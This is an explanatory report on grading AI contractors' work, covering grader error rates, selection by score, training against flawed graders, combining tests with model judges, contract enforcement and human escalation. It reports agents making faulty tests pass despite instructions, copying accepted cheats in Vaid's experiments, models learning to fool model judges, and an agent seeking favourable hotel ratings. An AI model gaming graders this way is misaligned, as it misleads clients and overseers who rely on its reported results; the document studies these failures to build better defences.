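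At least one large funder has capped attempts. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, the US National Institutes of Health reported that some researchers were submitting large numbers of grant applications, some of them possibly written with AI. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, the agency has accepted at most six a year from each lead researcher since 25 September 2025. The agency said it was worried about originality and the strain on reviewers rather than false passes, but a cap also limits false passes. A cap works only if whoever runs the grading can identify each applicant, which is harder when applicants are anonymous accounts or AI agents.

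### Choosing the candidate that scores highest

A contractor might write sixteen repairs, score them with a similar grader, and submit only the one with the highest score. Only one attempt reaches the gate, so a limit on attempts doesn't prevent this. The same selection occurs when a client collects sixteen repairs and pays for the one with the highest score.

A score reflects both the quality of the work and the grader's error, so the top score tends to belong to a submission that the grader overrates, even when nobody cheats. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. Suppose a change makes a system two points worse, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The change will look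 like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates it by about three points on average, so a loss of two points looks like a gain of one.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on code. A small Qwen model wrote sixteen solutions to each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without running them. Its judgments were compared with the results of hidden unit tests. With one solution per problem, the share that the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose the solution it rated best of the sixteen, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen solutions that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With a larger Qwen judge, the gap was still 38 points.

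Selection can improve work when the grader is good at telling correct submissions from incorrect ones, as SWE-RM did when it picked patches. But *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that model-based graders were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of research among several flawed ones than at comparing it with each flawed one separately. A client who selects by score therefore needs to measure the false-pass rate on the winners rather than on all the candidates.

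### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train language models, shows most clearly what happens when a submitter learns from a grader. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this over many problems. An AI contractor whose developer trains it on past payments would learn in much the same way.

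When the grader's errors are random, a short calculation shows how much they weaken the lesson. A good answer earns an average reward of *s*, the share of good work that passes, and a bad one earns *f*, the false-pass rate. If a share *b* of the answers is good, the average reward for the whole group is *f* + *b* × (*s* − *f*). Subtracting this average leaves:

good answer: (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *f*)

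bad answer: −*b* × (*s* − *f*)

Both contain *s* − *f*, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is called Youden's J. The refund grader has a J of 0.75, so its signal is three quarters as strong as a perfect grader's. When J is 0, good and bad answers get the same average reward and the model learns nothing useful. When J is negative, training favours bad answers. Many training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

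In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived from this that random errors should slow learning without changing the final result, as long as J is positive. When they added random errors to the test results used to train a small model to write Python programs, the model improved if J was positive and got worse if J was negative. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, found broad support for their prediction but also exceptions. One Qwen model reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Random errors also lowered the final result in some experiments with a fixed amount of training.

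The studies disagree about whether random false passes do more harm than random false failures. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, at the same J. It scored 20.8 without errors. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern. The score was 46.8 with 10% false passes added, 47.8 with 10% false failures added and 48.4 with neither. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) swapped the two rates in many combinations and found no consistent advantage either way. Nearly all of its results come from a single run per setting.

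### Errors that a submitter can find

The difference is much larger when errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the submission. A model can learn to produce a feature that earns a pass, whereas random errors give it nothing to learn. The false-pass rate then rises during training, so a rate measured at the start soon becomes too low.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted faults in a grader for sums with decimals and trained small models against it. Random errors mostly just delayed learning, as did a fault that rejected correct answers in one common format, because the models stopped using that format and kept improving. Faults that passed wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted close but wrong answers, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving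 because almost every answer earned the reward.

In two other versions, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model kept doing the sums and reached 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", it began to imitate computer code and make up the results, and its accuracy fell to under 1%. The damage depended on what the model did to earn the false pass and how often it did so before training. One grader with a higher error rate did less damage than another with a lower one, so a client can't judge this risk from the false-pass rate alone.

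Errors that a model cannot exploit do less harm. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, incomplete tests raised a model's score in training by 8.4 points but left its performance on new problems almost unchanged, and the false passes did not become more common. The synthesis concludes that whether a submitter can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often it occurs at first. Its evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none covered graders of long agent tasks, which are closest to paid work. Most of the tasks were mathematical.

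### How one accepted cheat spreads

Submitters can also adapt without training, by looking at earlier submissions that passed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

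Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected according to the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

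The tests passed cheats throughout, but more agents submitted them after the first was accepted. A sample collected before then would have badly underestimated the number of undeserved passes. The faulty test also wrongly failed honest work, which left cheating as the only way to pass. False failures can lead to false passes when submitters see what it takes to get paid.

Correcting the verdict afterwards helped only partly. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. When an honest agent gave a warning, 20% of agents cheated if it came before acceptance and 82% if it came after. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared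 with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a cheat that Vaid had planted. Other models varied widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task contained a test that honest work could not pass, so the rates may be much lower where the tests are sound. Still, a marketplace that publishes accepted work should check it before contractors can see it. Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

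### Tests and models under pressure

Submitters can exploit both kinds of grader. Resubmitting the same work to a test-based grader rarely changes the result, but anyone who finds a gap in the tests can use it every time. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which an automated search found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks at the first attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

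Submitters can influence a model-based grader in more ways than a test-based one, because its verdict depends on how a submission reads as well as what it does. Zhou trained a small Qwen model on its own grades for its answers to school maths problems. The share of wrong answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 91%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also passed more of the wrong answers after training, although the model had never trained against them. A panel of three judges from different families still passed 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to agree.

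A model that checks its own answers may also miss most bad work even before submitters adapt to it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public tests caught 82% to 91% of incorrect programs, while a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught 9% to 13% of the incorrect answers. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the grader.

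Known gaps are easier to close in a test than in a model-based grader, because the test's owner can add the missing check and confirm that it works. According to the synthesis, strengthening one set of scripted graders cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. Training model-based graders on known exploits also greatly reduced false passes, but a new search still found inputs that fooled them 9% to 31% of the time. Strictness alone is a poor defence, because some of the graders that were hardest to fool in *VerifierBench* also rejected most valid work.

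Zhou's judge passed 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submission. A judge that works independently can pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The method therefore needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, the method reduced the larger judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased the smallest judge's from 59 to 64. It is also harder to apply to open-ended work such as the refund repair, where two correct solutions may have little code in common.

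## Ways to combine tests with model judgement

The shop owner can run tests on a refund repair and also have a model read it, but then needs a rule for combining the two verdicts into one. Suppose the tests pass 20% of bad repairs and fail 5% of good ones, like the hypothetical grader in the first section, and the model passes 25% of bad repairs and fails 10% of good ones.

### Requiring both passes or accepting either

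Under the strictest rule, the owner pays only if a repair passes the tests and the model approves it. We assume for now that the graders' errors are independent, so a bad repair that passes the tests is no more likely than any other bad repair to be approved by the model. The chance that a bad repair passes both is then 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. For a good repair, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the rule rejects 14.5% of good repairs.

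Under the most lenient rule, a repair passes if either grader accepts it. A bad repair fails only if both graders reject it. The chance of that is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, so 40% of bad repairs pass. A good repair fails only if both graders wrongly reject it, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

The last two columns apply these rates to the pool of skilled contractors, with 800 good repairs and 200 bad ones.

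| Rule | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Bad repairs paid for | Good repairs unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20% | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| Model alone | 25% | 10% | 50 | 80 |
| Both must pass | 5% | 14.5% | 10 | 116 |
| Either may pass | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 4 |

Compared with the tests alone, each combined rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the choice depends on what the errors cost. A false pass costs the owner $900, and a false failure costs the owner $100. Across this pool, the owner's losses from mistakes are $40,000 with the tests alone, $20,600 if work must pass both the tests and the model, and $72,400 if passing either is enough. If the contractors' gains and losses count too, a false pass costs $400 and a false failure costs $600. Requiring both passes is then the worst of the three rules, at $73,600, and accepting either is the best, at $34,400.

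The chance that a repair is good, given each pair of verdicts, explains the reversal.

| Tests | Model | Good, among skilled contractors | Good, in the open call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 99% | 81% |
| Pass | Fail | 72% | 14% |
| Fail | Pass | 47% | 5% |
| Fail | Fail | 3% | 0.2% |

The owner's threshold is 90%, and among skilled contractors only a repair that passes both graders reaches it. The joint threshold is 40%, and any repair that passes at least one grader reaches it. In the open call, even a repair that passes both falls short of 90%, so the owner would need a third source of evidence before paying.

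### When both graders make the same mistakes

If the errors overlap fully, every bad repair that passes the tests also passes the model. Requiring repairs to pass both then leaves the false-pass rate at 20%, so the owner pays for a second grader that catches no additional bad repairs. The false-failure rate rises from 5% to 10% because the model fails some good repairs that pass the tests.

To measure the overlap, the owner runs both graders on the same calibration set and counts the bad submissions that pass both. Suppose the set contains 200 bad repairs, of which the tests pass 40 and the model passes 50. With independent errors, about 10 would pass both. If 24 do, the combined false-pass rate is 12%, more than twice the 5% calculated above. A standard formula connects this count to a correlation:

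share of bad work that passes both = *f₁* × *f₂* + *r* × √(*f₁*(1 − *f₁*) × *f₂*(1 − *f₂*))

Here *f₁* and *f₂* are the two false-pass rates, and *r* is the correlation between the graders' verdicts on bad work. An *r* of 0 means the verdicts are independent, and the 24 shared errors correspond to an *r* of about 0.4. The owner should count shared errors on good submissions separately, because a single correlation over all submissions doesn't show which kind of error the graders share, and the two rules depend on different kinds.

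When tests and a model judge make the same mistake, it often has a single cause. If one model writes the tests and also judges the repair, it can misread the specification and make the same error in both. If both graders rely on the contractor's description of the change, a false description can lead both to the wrong grade. Graders that examine different evidence share fewer causes of error. For the refund repair, the tests can run the shop's software while the model reads the code.

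Tests and models can make the same errors even though they use different evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) graded solutions to short programming problems both with panels of seven models, which read the solutions, and with a small set of tests, which ran them. On LiveCodeBench, the tests' errors had almost no correlation with the models' errors (−0.04), while the correlation between one model's errors and another's was 0.26. On two other benchmarks, the correlation between tests and models was 0.31, about the same as between models (0.28). Some solutions are hard to judge by either method. When the models split four to three on those two benchmarks, their majority was right 62% of the time, compared with 82% overall. The tests were also less accurate on these solutions, at 82% compared with 88%.

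Running code can still correct mistakes that models make when they judge it by reading. In one of Shu's examples, a solution used a short formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. The formula was correct and the solution passed the tests, but four of the seven models rejected it, one of them because of an error in its own derivation.

A combination can also do worse than its better member. On the same two benchmarks, Shu replaced one majority vote with the tests' verdict whenever the seven models split four to three. The share of correct verdicts rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, but the tests alone reached 87.6%. Replacing one vote can change only a four-to-three result, so it could not correct the 370 of the panel's 569 errors that had wider margins. The comparison favours the tests, because a larger test set that included them determined which verdicts were correct,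 so they could never wrongly fail a solution. But panels of models alone show the same pattern. On one dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, and the majority vote of nine models was right 77.7% of the time.

A model can get different evidence by reading the record of how an AI contractor did the work. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A grader that sees only the final result cannot use this evidence. But the record also contains the agent's own commentary, which can mislead a grader, as the experiments on patch selection below suggest. The owner can leave out the commentary and give the model the commands and their outputs.

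### A model that reviews the passes

The owner can save money by running the tests first and sending the model only the repairs that pass. In the open call, the model then reads 350 repairs instead of 1,000. Zendesk's billing checks use this order, with fixed rules followed by a model. The final verdicts are the same as when both graders check every repair and must both pass it, so false passes fall and false failures rise. This holds only if the model judges each repair as it would have without the tests, so it is safer not to tell the model that the repair has passed them.

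If a model grades only the repairs that passed the tests, its error rates on all submissions may not apply. The bad repairs it receives are the ones the tests missed, and these may be harder or easier for a model to recognise. The owner therefore has to measure the model's errors on repairs that passed the tests.

In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) used a model to review code translations that had passed an automatic check. AI systems translated scientific programs between three ways of writing parallel code, and 999 attempts produced output. About 700 of these passed the check, which required the program to end normally and print no failure message. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged the results more strictly and rejected 117 of the passes, which is about 17% of them and 11.7% of the 999.

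The largest group of rejected programs, 31, were placeholders that did little or none of the real computation, including one that filled its output with zeros. Another 28 had numerical errors, and 25 skipped the step that verifies the result. For example, one program printed "PASS" even though the translation had removed the comparison behind that message. The automatic check was so weak that a model could easily catch faults it missed. A test that compared the numbers with the original program's output would probably have caught many of the same faults.

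No expert checked the 117 rejections, so it is unclear how many were correct. A model with the hypothetical error rates used above would reject 117 of 700 programs if only about 72 were bad, and 63 of those rejections would be mistaken. The published examples look like real faults, but Shen and colleagues chose one for each type, so they may not be representative.

Requiring models to demonstrate their objections can limit mistaken ones. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a model's objection to a patch that had passed its tests counted only if running a counterexample confirmed it. The researchers turned these counterexamples into new tests, keeping a test only if the reference solution and every patch not found faulty passed it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the patches found faulty, without knowing the verdicts.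 One found 10 incorrect and the other 12, so some objections remained open to dispute even after a demonstration, perhaps because the counterexample assumed something the task did not say.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a check that can overturn a model's rejection of a program. The model must propose a fix when it rejects a program. Another program then runs the original and fixed versions on the existing tests and on additional inputs. If both versions pass and behave identically, the check treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the rejection to a pass. This can correct an over-strict model, but it can also overturn a justified rejection if the inputs don't expose the fault. For example, a repair to refund code might ignore repeat requests for only one second. If every input sent the second request within that second, the faulty repair would behave exactly like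 a correct one and would pass.

### A model that reviews the failures

The owner can instead pay for every repair that passes the tests and have the model review the rest. This gives the same verdicts as accepting any repair that passes either grader, so it produces fewer false failures but more false passes. Among skilled contractors, the model would review 200 repairs that failed the tests and approve 36 of the 40 good ones, but also 40 of the 160 bad ones. In the open call, it would approve 9 of the 10 good repairs that failed the tests and 160 of the 640 bad ones. Reviewing failures makes sense only if the tests reject a lot of good work or the model rarely passes bad work.

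Both conditions held in a study from June 2026. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, graded an AI data analyst's answers to 153 questions that each had one correct number. The work went through three layers:

1. A strict program extracted up to three candidate numbers from the relevant part of the output and accepted the answer if the closest was within 2% of the correct value.
2. If the program rejected the answer, GPT-4o mini read the full output, identified the number the analyst intended and compared it with the correct value, allowing a difference of 3%.
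3. A person inspected short excerpts and then read the full record of all 153 tasks to assign the final label.

The person judged 72 answers correct and 81 wrong. The strict program accepted 62 of the correct answers, and adding the model raised the total to 70. Neither accepted any of the wrong answers, but the true false-pass rate could still be nearly 4%. One person did all the labelling and could see the automatic grades while reading the excerpts. This probably introduced little bias, because the answers were numerical and the tolerance was fixed.

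The model only had to find a number in a long text, and the correct number was already known. This is a much narrower job than judging a repair. It suggests that when an answer can take many forms, graders could use a model to put the answer into a standard form and a fixed rule to check whether it is right.

Asking for a clearly formatted answer helped even more than adding a second grader. The analyst often buried its result among other figures, so the system sent up to two follow-up messages asking for a single number. Without those messages, the strict program would have accepted only 17 of the 72 correct answers, and adding the model would have raised that to only 25. Clients can prevent many false failures by specifying the form of the answer they want.

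When a model is asked a broader question, a client can use its confidence to decide which test failures to overturn. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests written to catch bugs in code changes. Several models examined each failing test, its error and the code change, then scored how likely the failure was to reveal a real bug. Across 600 failures, over 98% of those the models most confidently called false alarms were false alarms, though that figure depends on how common false alarms were among all the failures. A client could overturn only the failures that the models most confidently call false alarms.

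### Adding scores together

If the tests and the model each return only pass or fail, combining them in a weighted score gives one of the rules in the first table, or a rule that passes everything or fails everything, whatever the weights and pass mark. Weighted scores become useful when the graders return more detailed information, such as the number of tests passed or an estimated probability that the work is correct.

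A plain average allows a strength in one area to make up for a serious fault in another. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) rates coding assistants by averaging six measures. A model judges five of them, including the end result and how pleasant the session was, and the sixth consists of fixed checks such as tests. A session that scored 0 on the fixed checks and 90 out of 100 on each of the other measures would average 75. The five judged measures also rise and fall together across the 15 assistants, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.96, so the average largely counts one general impression five times. Averaging does little harm when a team uses the score to compare its assistants, but if payment depends on the score, it could release money for a repair that does not work.

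In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined tests with model judgement more carefully to choose among patches for software bugs. Their agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A second AI agent wrote tests for each task, and a trained model read the record of each attempt and estimated the chance that its patch was correct. The chosen patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests.

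Choosing by tests alone gave a correct patch on 43.7% of tasks, and choosing by the model's score gave 42.8%. The two methods had different weaknesses. The tests often could not separate the candidates, because on most tasks fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the leading correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others failed the correct solution. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed right ones.

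The model could separate the candidates more finely, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its own work. When the model saw only the final patch, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case where it approved a wrong patch, the passages it weighted most included the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled unusual cases.

The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest model scores. It then gives each one:

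combined score = number of tests passed + model's score

The model's score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. If patches A and B both pass nine tests, with model scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and patch C passes eight with a score of 0.95, the method picks B. It chose a correct patch on 51.0% of tasks, at least seven percentage points more than either grader alone. Without the initial shortlist, the figure was 49.8%. Jain, Singh and colleagues suggest that the shortlist limits the damage from toxic tests.

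The agent in that study was much weaker than current ones, so the gain may be different today. But the two graders have different weaknesses, with plausible causes that do not depend on the agent, and the method uses each grader where the other is weak.

### Criteria written after reading the code

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, January 2026) tests a different way of giving a model better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the project's code and then writes a rubric for the task. The criteria cover whether the edits are limited to what the fix needs, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met or unmet without running the patch, and the score is the weighted share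 of criteria met. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues withheld the record of the agent's work from GPT-5 because of the effect that Jain, Singh and colleagues found.

The researchers had two Qwen models write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified and compared several ways of choosing one.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% | 33.6% |
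| GPT-5 scores the patch directly | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| Agentic rubric | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| Best possible choice | 65.6% | 51.4% |

When Claude wrote the rubric from the task description alone, without exploring the code, the results fell by 1.4 and 4.0 points. In one case, that rubric required a patch that "targets code paths" for a certain kind of operator, while the rubric written after reading the code required a new method with a particular name. The second criterion is much easier to mark consistently, but it can fail a correct patch that solves the problem differently, just as an over-strict test can. Patches by the projects' own developers, all of which pass the official tests, averaged 0.82 against Claude's rubrics. They lost points mostly for where and how much they edited.

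The study also examined patches on 100 tasks that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's complaints about them as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as over-specified, redundant or otherwise mistaken. No expert checked these classifications, so both shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, requiring work to pass both the tests and the rubric would often fail good work because of mistaken complaints. In an appendix, Raghavendra and colleagues report that a simple combination of rubrics and generated tests chose patches better than either alone.

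Like the SWE-RM results, the figures from both studies describe picking the best of several patches, but a gate needs a pass mark that works for single submissions across different tasks. Selection also returns a patch even when every candidate is wrong. In *R2E-Gym*, all 26 patches were wrong on 35.6% of tasks. A client who paid for the chosen patch on every task would have made 49% of the payments for patches that failed the official tests.

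In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, the rubric scored a patch that passed the official tests higher than one that failed about 89% of the time. This figure is closer to the evidence needed for a pass-or-fail decision, but an operator would still have to choose a pass mark and measure the rates of false passes and false failures at that mark.

### Models that write or audit the tests

A model can also influence the verdict indirectly by writing the tests or checking them for mistakes. The verdict then comes from a repeatable program that the owner can inspect before anyone submits work, but one mistake in the tests affects every submission.

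Model-written tests tend to fail too many good solutions, and loosening them lets more bad ones pass. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) measured both effects on 30 tasks drawn from programmers' conversations with an AI assistant. The original tests wrongly failed 68.0% of good patches by one AI model and 80.9% of those by another. An automatic revision cut these rates to 34.0% and 48.9% but raised the false-pass rates by 16.2 and 17.5 percentage points. Balanced accuracy still rose by 8.9 and 7.2 points, though a client who mainly feared paying for bad work might have preferred the original tests. GPT-6 Astra labelled the patches as good or bad, so these rates measure agreement with another model.

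Yin and colleagues found that model-written graders often reject every valid solution, and they suggest ways to loosen tests selectively. Whoever writes a grader should trace each condition to something in the task, then try the grader on a solution that differs in a way the task allows and on another that breaks exactly one requirement. The writer should also distinguish a check that could not run from a requirement that the solution failed. Yin and colleagues did not measure how much these steps help.

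An audit compares existing tests with a model's verdicts and investigates the disagreements, as the researchers did when they repaired *OpenComputer*'s checks. The model does not have to be more accurate than the tests, because its verdicts are used only to choose which cases to examine. Unlike the rules that combine two verdicts, an audit can reduce both kinds of error. But it misses mistakes that the model and the tests share, so it also helps to examine some cases on which they agree.

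### Clauses that need a proof and clauses that need a judgement

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) divides an agreement into clauses and gives each one the strictest kind of check it allows. The two parties write the contract in a formal language. An AI agent does the work inside a controlled program called the Airlock, which holds the payment and is the agent's only route to the outside world. Before each action, such as a booking, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract's clauses. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

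Their main example is a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. Three clauses must hold at all times:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The family's passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's €300 fee is in escrow. The Airlock releases it when the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family does not have to approve the payment and cannot withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

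The system can record the budget, the passport's destination and the completion of the trip, so the agent can prove statements about them. Whether a hotel suits the family is a matter of judgement, so the parties agree at signing on a particular model and prompt to rate each hotel from photos and reviews, and the contract treats the rating as true. The agent proves only that the recorded rating is at least 7. If the model overrates a noisy hotel, the proof is still valid even though the hotel doesn't suit the family.

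The contract does limit some ways of exploiting the model. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same 5, because the contract records the first answer and reuses it for the same hotel and evidence. The agent therefore can't get a better rating by repeating the request, but it can still look for another hotel that the model overrates. If each unsuitable hotel had an independent 10% chance of getting a passing rating, an agent that tried 20 of them would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that passed.

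Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that the Airlock and the descriptions of its tools are correct. If the booking service can charge a fee that its description leaves out, the budget proof no longer protects the family. Writing the contract also takes substantial work, because enforcement cannot correct a clause that fails to express what the parties meant. For the refund repair, such a contract could guarantee that the $500 moves only after the agreed tests pass and the agreed model approves, but it could not make either verdict more accurate.

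### Dividing the criteria for a paid repair

The same division works without formal proofs. Before anyone starts the job, the owner lists the criteria in the specification and assigns each one as follows:

1. If a result that a program can observe separates acceptable work from unacceptable work, write a test for that result. Test the effect, such as the number of refunds, and leave open how the contractor achieves it.
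2. If a program could check the answer but the answer can take many forms, specify a form in advance, or have a model convert the answer and let a fixed rule decide.
3. If the criterion requires reading or judgement, give a model that one question, with evidence that the tests do not use, and decide beforehand whether an unfavourable answer blocks payment.
4. If neither a test nor a model can observe what matters, leave the criterion to a person.

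For the refund repair, this gives four checks.

| Criterion | Grader | Evidence | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund per order, with clicks 0.1, 3 and 60 seconds apart | Test | Refund records in a copy of the shop's database | Must pass |
| The rest of the checkout still works | Test | Results of ordinary purchases and refunds | Must pass |
| The fix also covers cases the tests don't try | Model | The change and the surrounding code, without the contractor's description | Blocks payment if a new test shows a double refund |
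| The code follows the project's conventions | Model | The change and the project's written rules | Blocks payment only if the specification requires it |

No check mentions the error message after the second click, because the specification leaves that choice to the contractor.

The third check reduces false passes without letting every mistaken objection block a payment. Suppose the model can produce a failing test for 80% of its correct objections but only 10% of its mistaken ones. It then blocks 60% of bad repairs instead of 75%, and 1% of good ones instead of 10%. If the model's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the combined false-pass rate is 8% and the false-failure rate is about 6%. Among the skilled contractors, the owner would pay for 16 bad repairs and leave 48 good ones unpaid. If the model could block a payment without a failing test, those numbers would be 10 and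 116.

The owner can confirm that a new test reflects the specification before adding it to the suite, where it could block someone's payment. For example, if the model finds a repair that ignores repeat requests for only five minutes, the owner can add a test that repeats a request after ten minutes, which will catch later repairs with the same flaw.

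## Human review, appeals and audits

Even when tests and models are combined well, their verdicts on some refund repairs are little better than guesses. Having a person review every repair would remove almost all the savings from automated grading. In *selective grading*, the automated grader gives each verdict a confidence score, and the gate acts on the verdict only if the score reaches a threshold. The other cases go to a more expensive grader, usually a person. The share of cases that the automated grader decides is its *coverage*.

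### Setting the confidence threshold

The operator first chooses a target, for example that at most 10% of the automated verdicts should be wrong. The operator then finds the lowest threshold that meets this target on a calibration set, such as 500 marketplace repairs that experts have labelled.

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts at or above it | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
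|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the observed error rate of 9% (36 errors in 400 verdicts) is within the 10% target, but the true rate could be nearly 12%. The operator should therefore start with the strictest threshold, lower it step by step, and stop before the upper confidence limit on the error rate exceeds 10%. Here that gives a threshold of 0.90 and 60% coverage. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proved in *Trust or Escalate* that this procedure keeps the true error rate within the target with a probability that the operator chooses in advance.

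The guarantee covers all automated verdicts together, so it may not help a client who mainly fears false passes. Suppose a grader decides 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate, passing 100 and failing 900. If all 50 errors were among the passes, half of the payments would go to bad work. To prevent this, the operator can run the procedure on the passes alone, with a separate target and threshold.

### How much the grader can decide alone

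Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers, where the grader had to pick the one people preferred. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed it to a stronger model if its confidence was too low. The researchers wanted the verdicts to match people's choices at least 85% of the time, and used 500 labelled pairs to set the confidence thresholds. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the models decided 63.2% of the pairs on average and met the target in 91% of the runs, close to the 90% the researchers had asked for. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.85 covered 95.2% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the runs.

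*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used a different calculation that accepts more verdicts. With a target error rate of 10%, the observed rate averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage ranged from 25% to 98%, depending on the model and the collection of answers. A stricter target reduced coverage sharply. On one collection, a 70-billion-parameter model decided 54% of the pairs at a 10% target and only 7% at a 5% target. The guarantee is weaker than Jung and colleagues' because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets. A marketplace has only one, and an unlucky sample could put its error rate above the target.

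Most gates judge one submission at a time, as the graders did in a later study by the same team. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), models decided whether single answers to factual questions were correct. An unsure model searched the web and judged again, and if it was still unsure it gave no verdict. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every combination of models and questions. Coverage, the share of answers that received a verdict, was between 14% and 100% at a 20% target. At a 5% target it never exceeded 21% and was often close to zero. The web search raised coverage substantially in some cases, including from 7% to 82% for one model at the 20% target.

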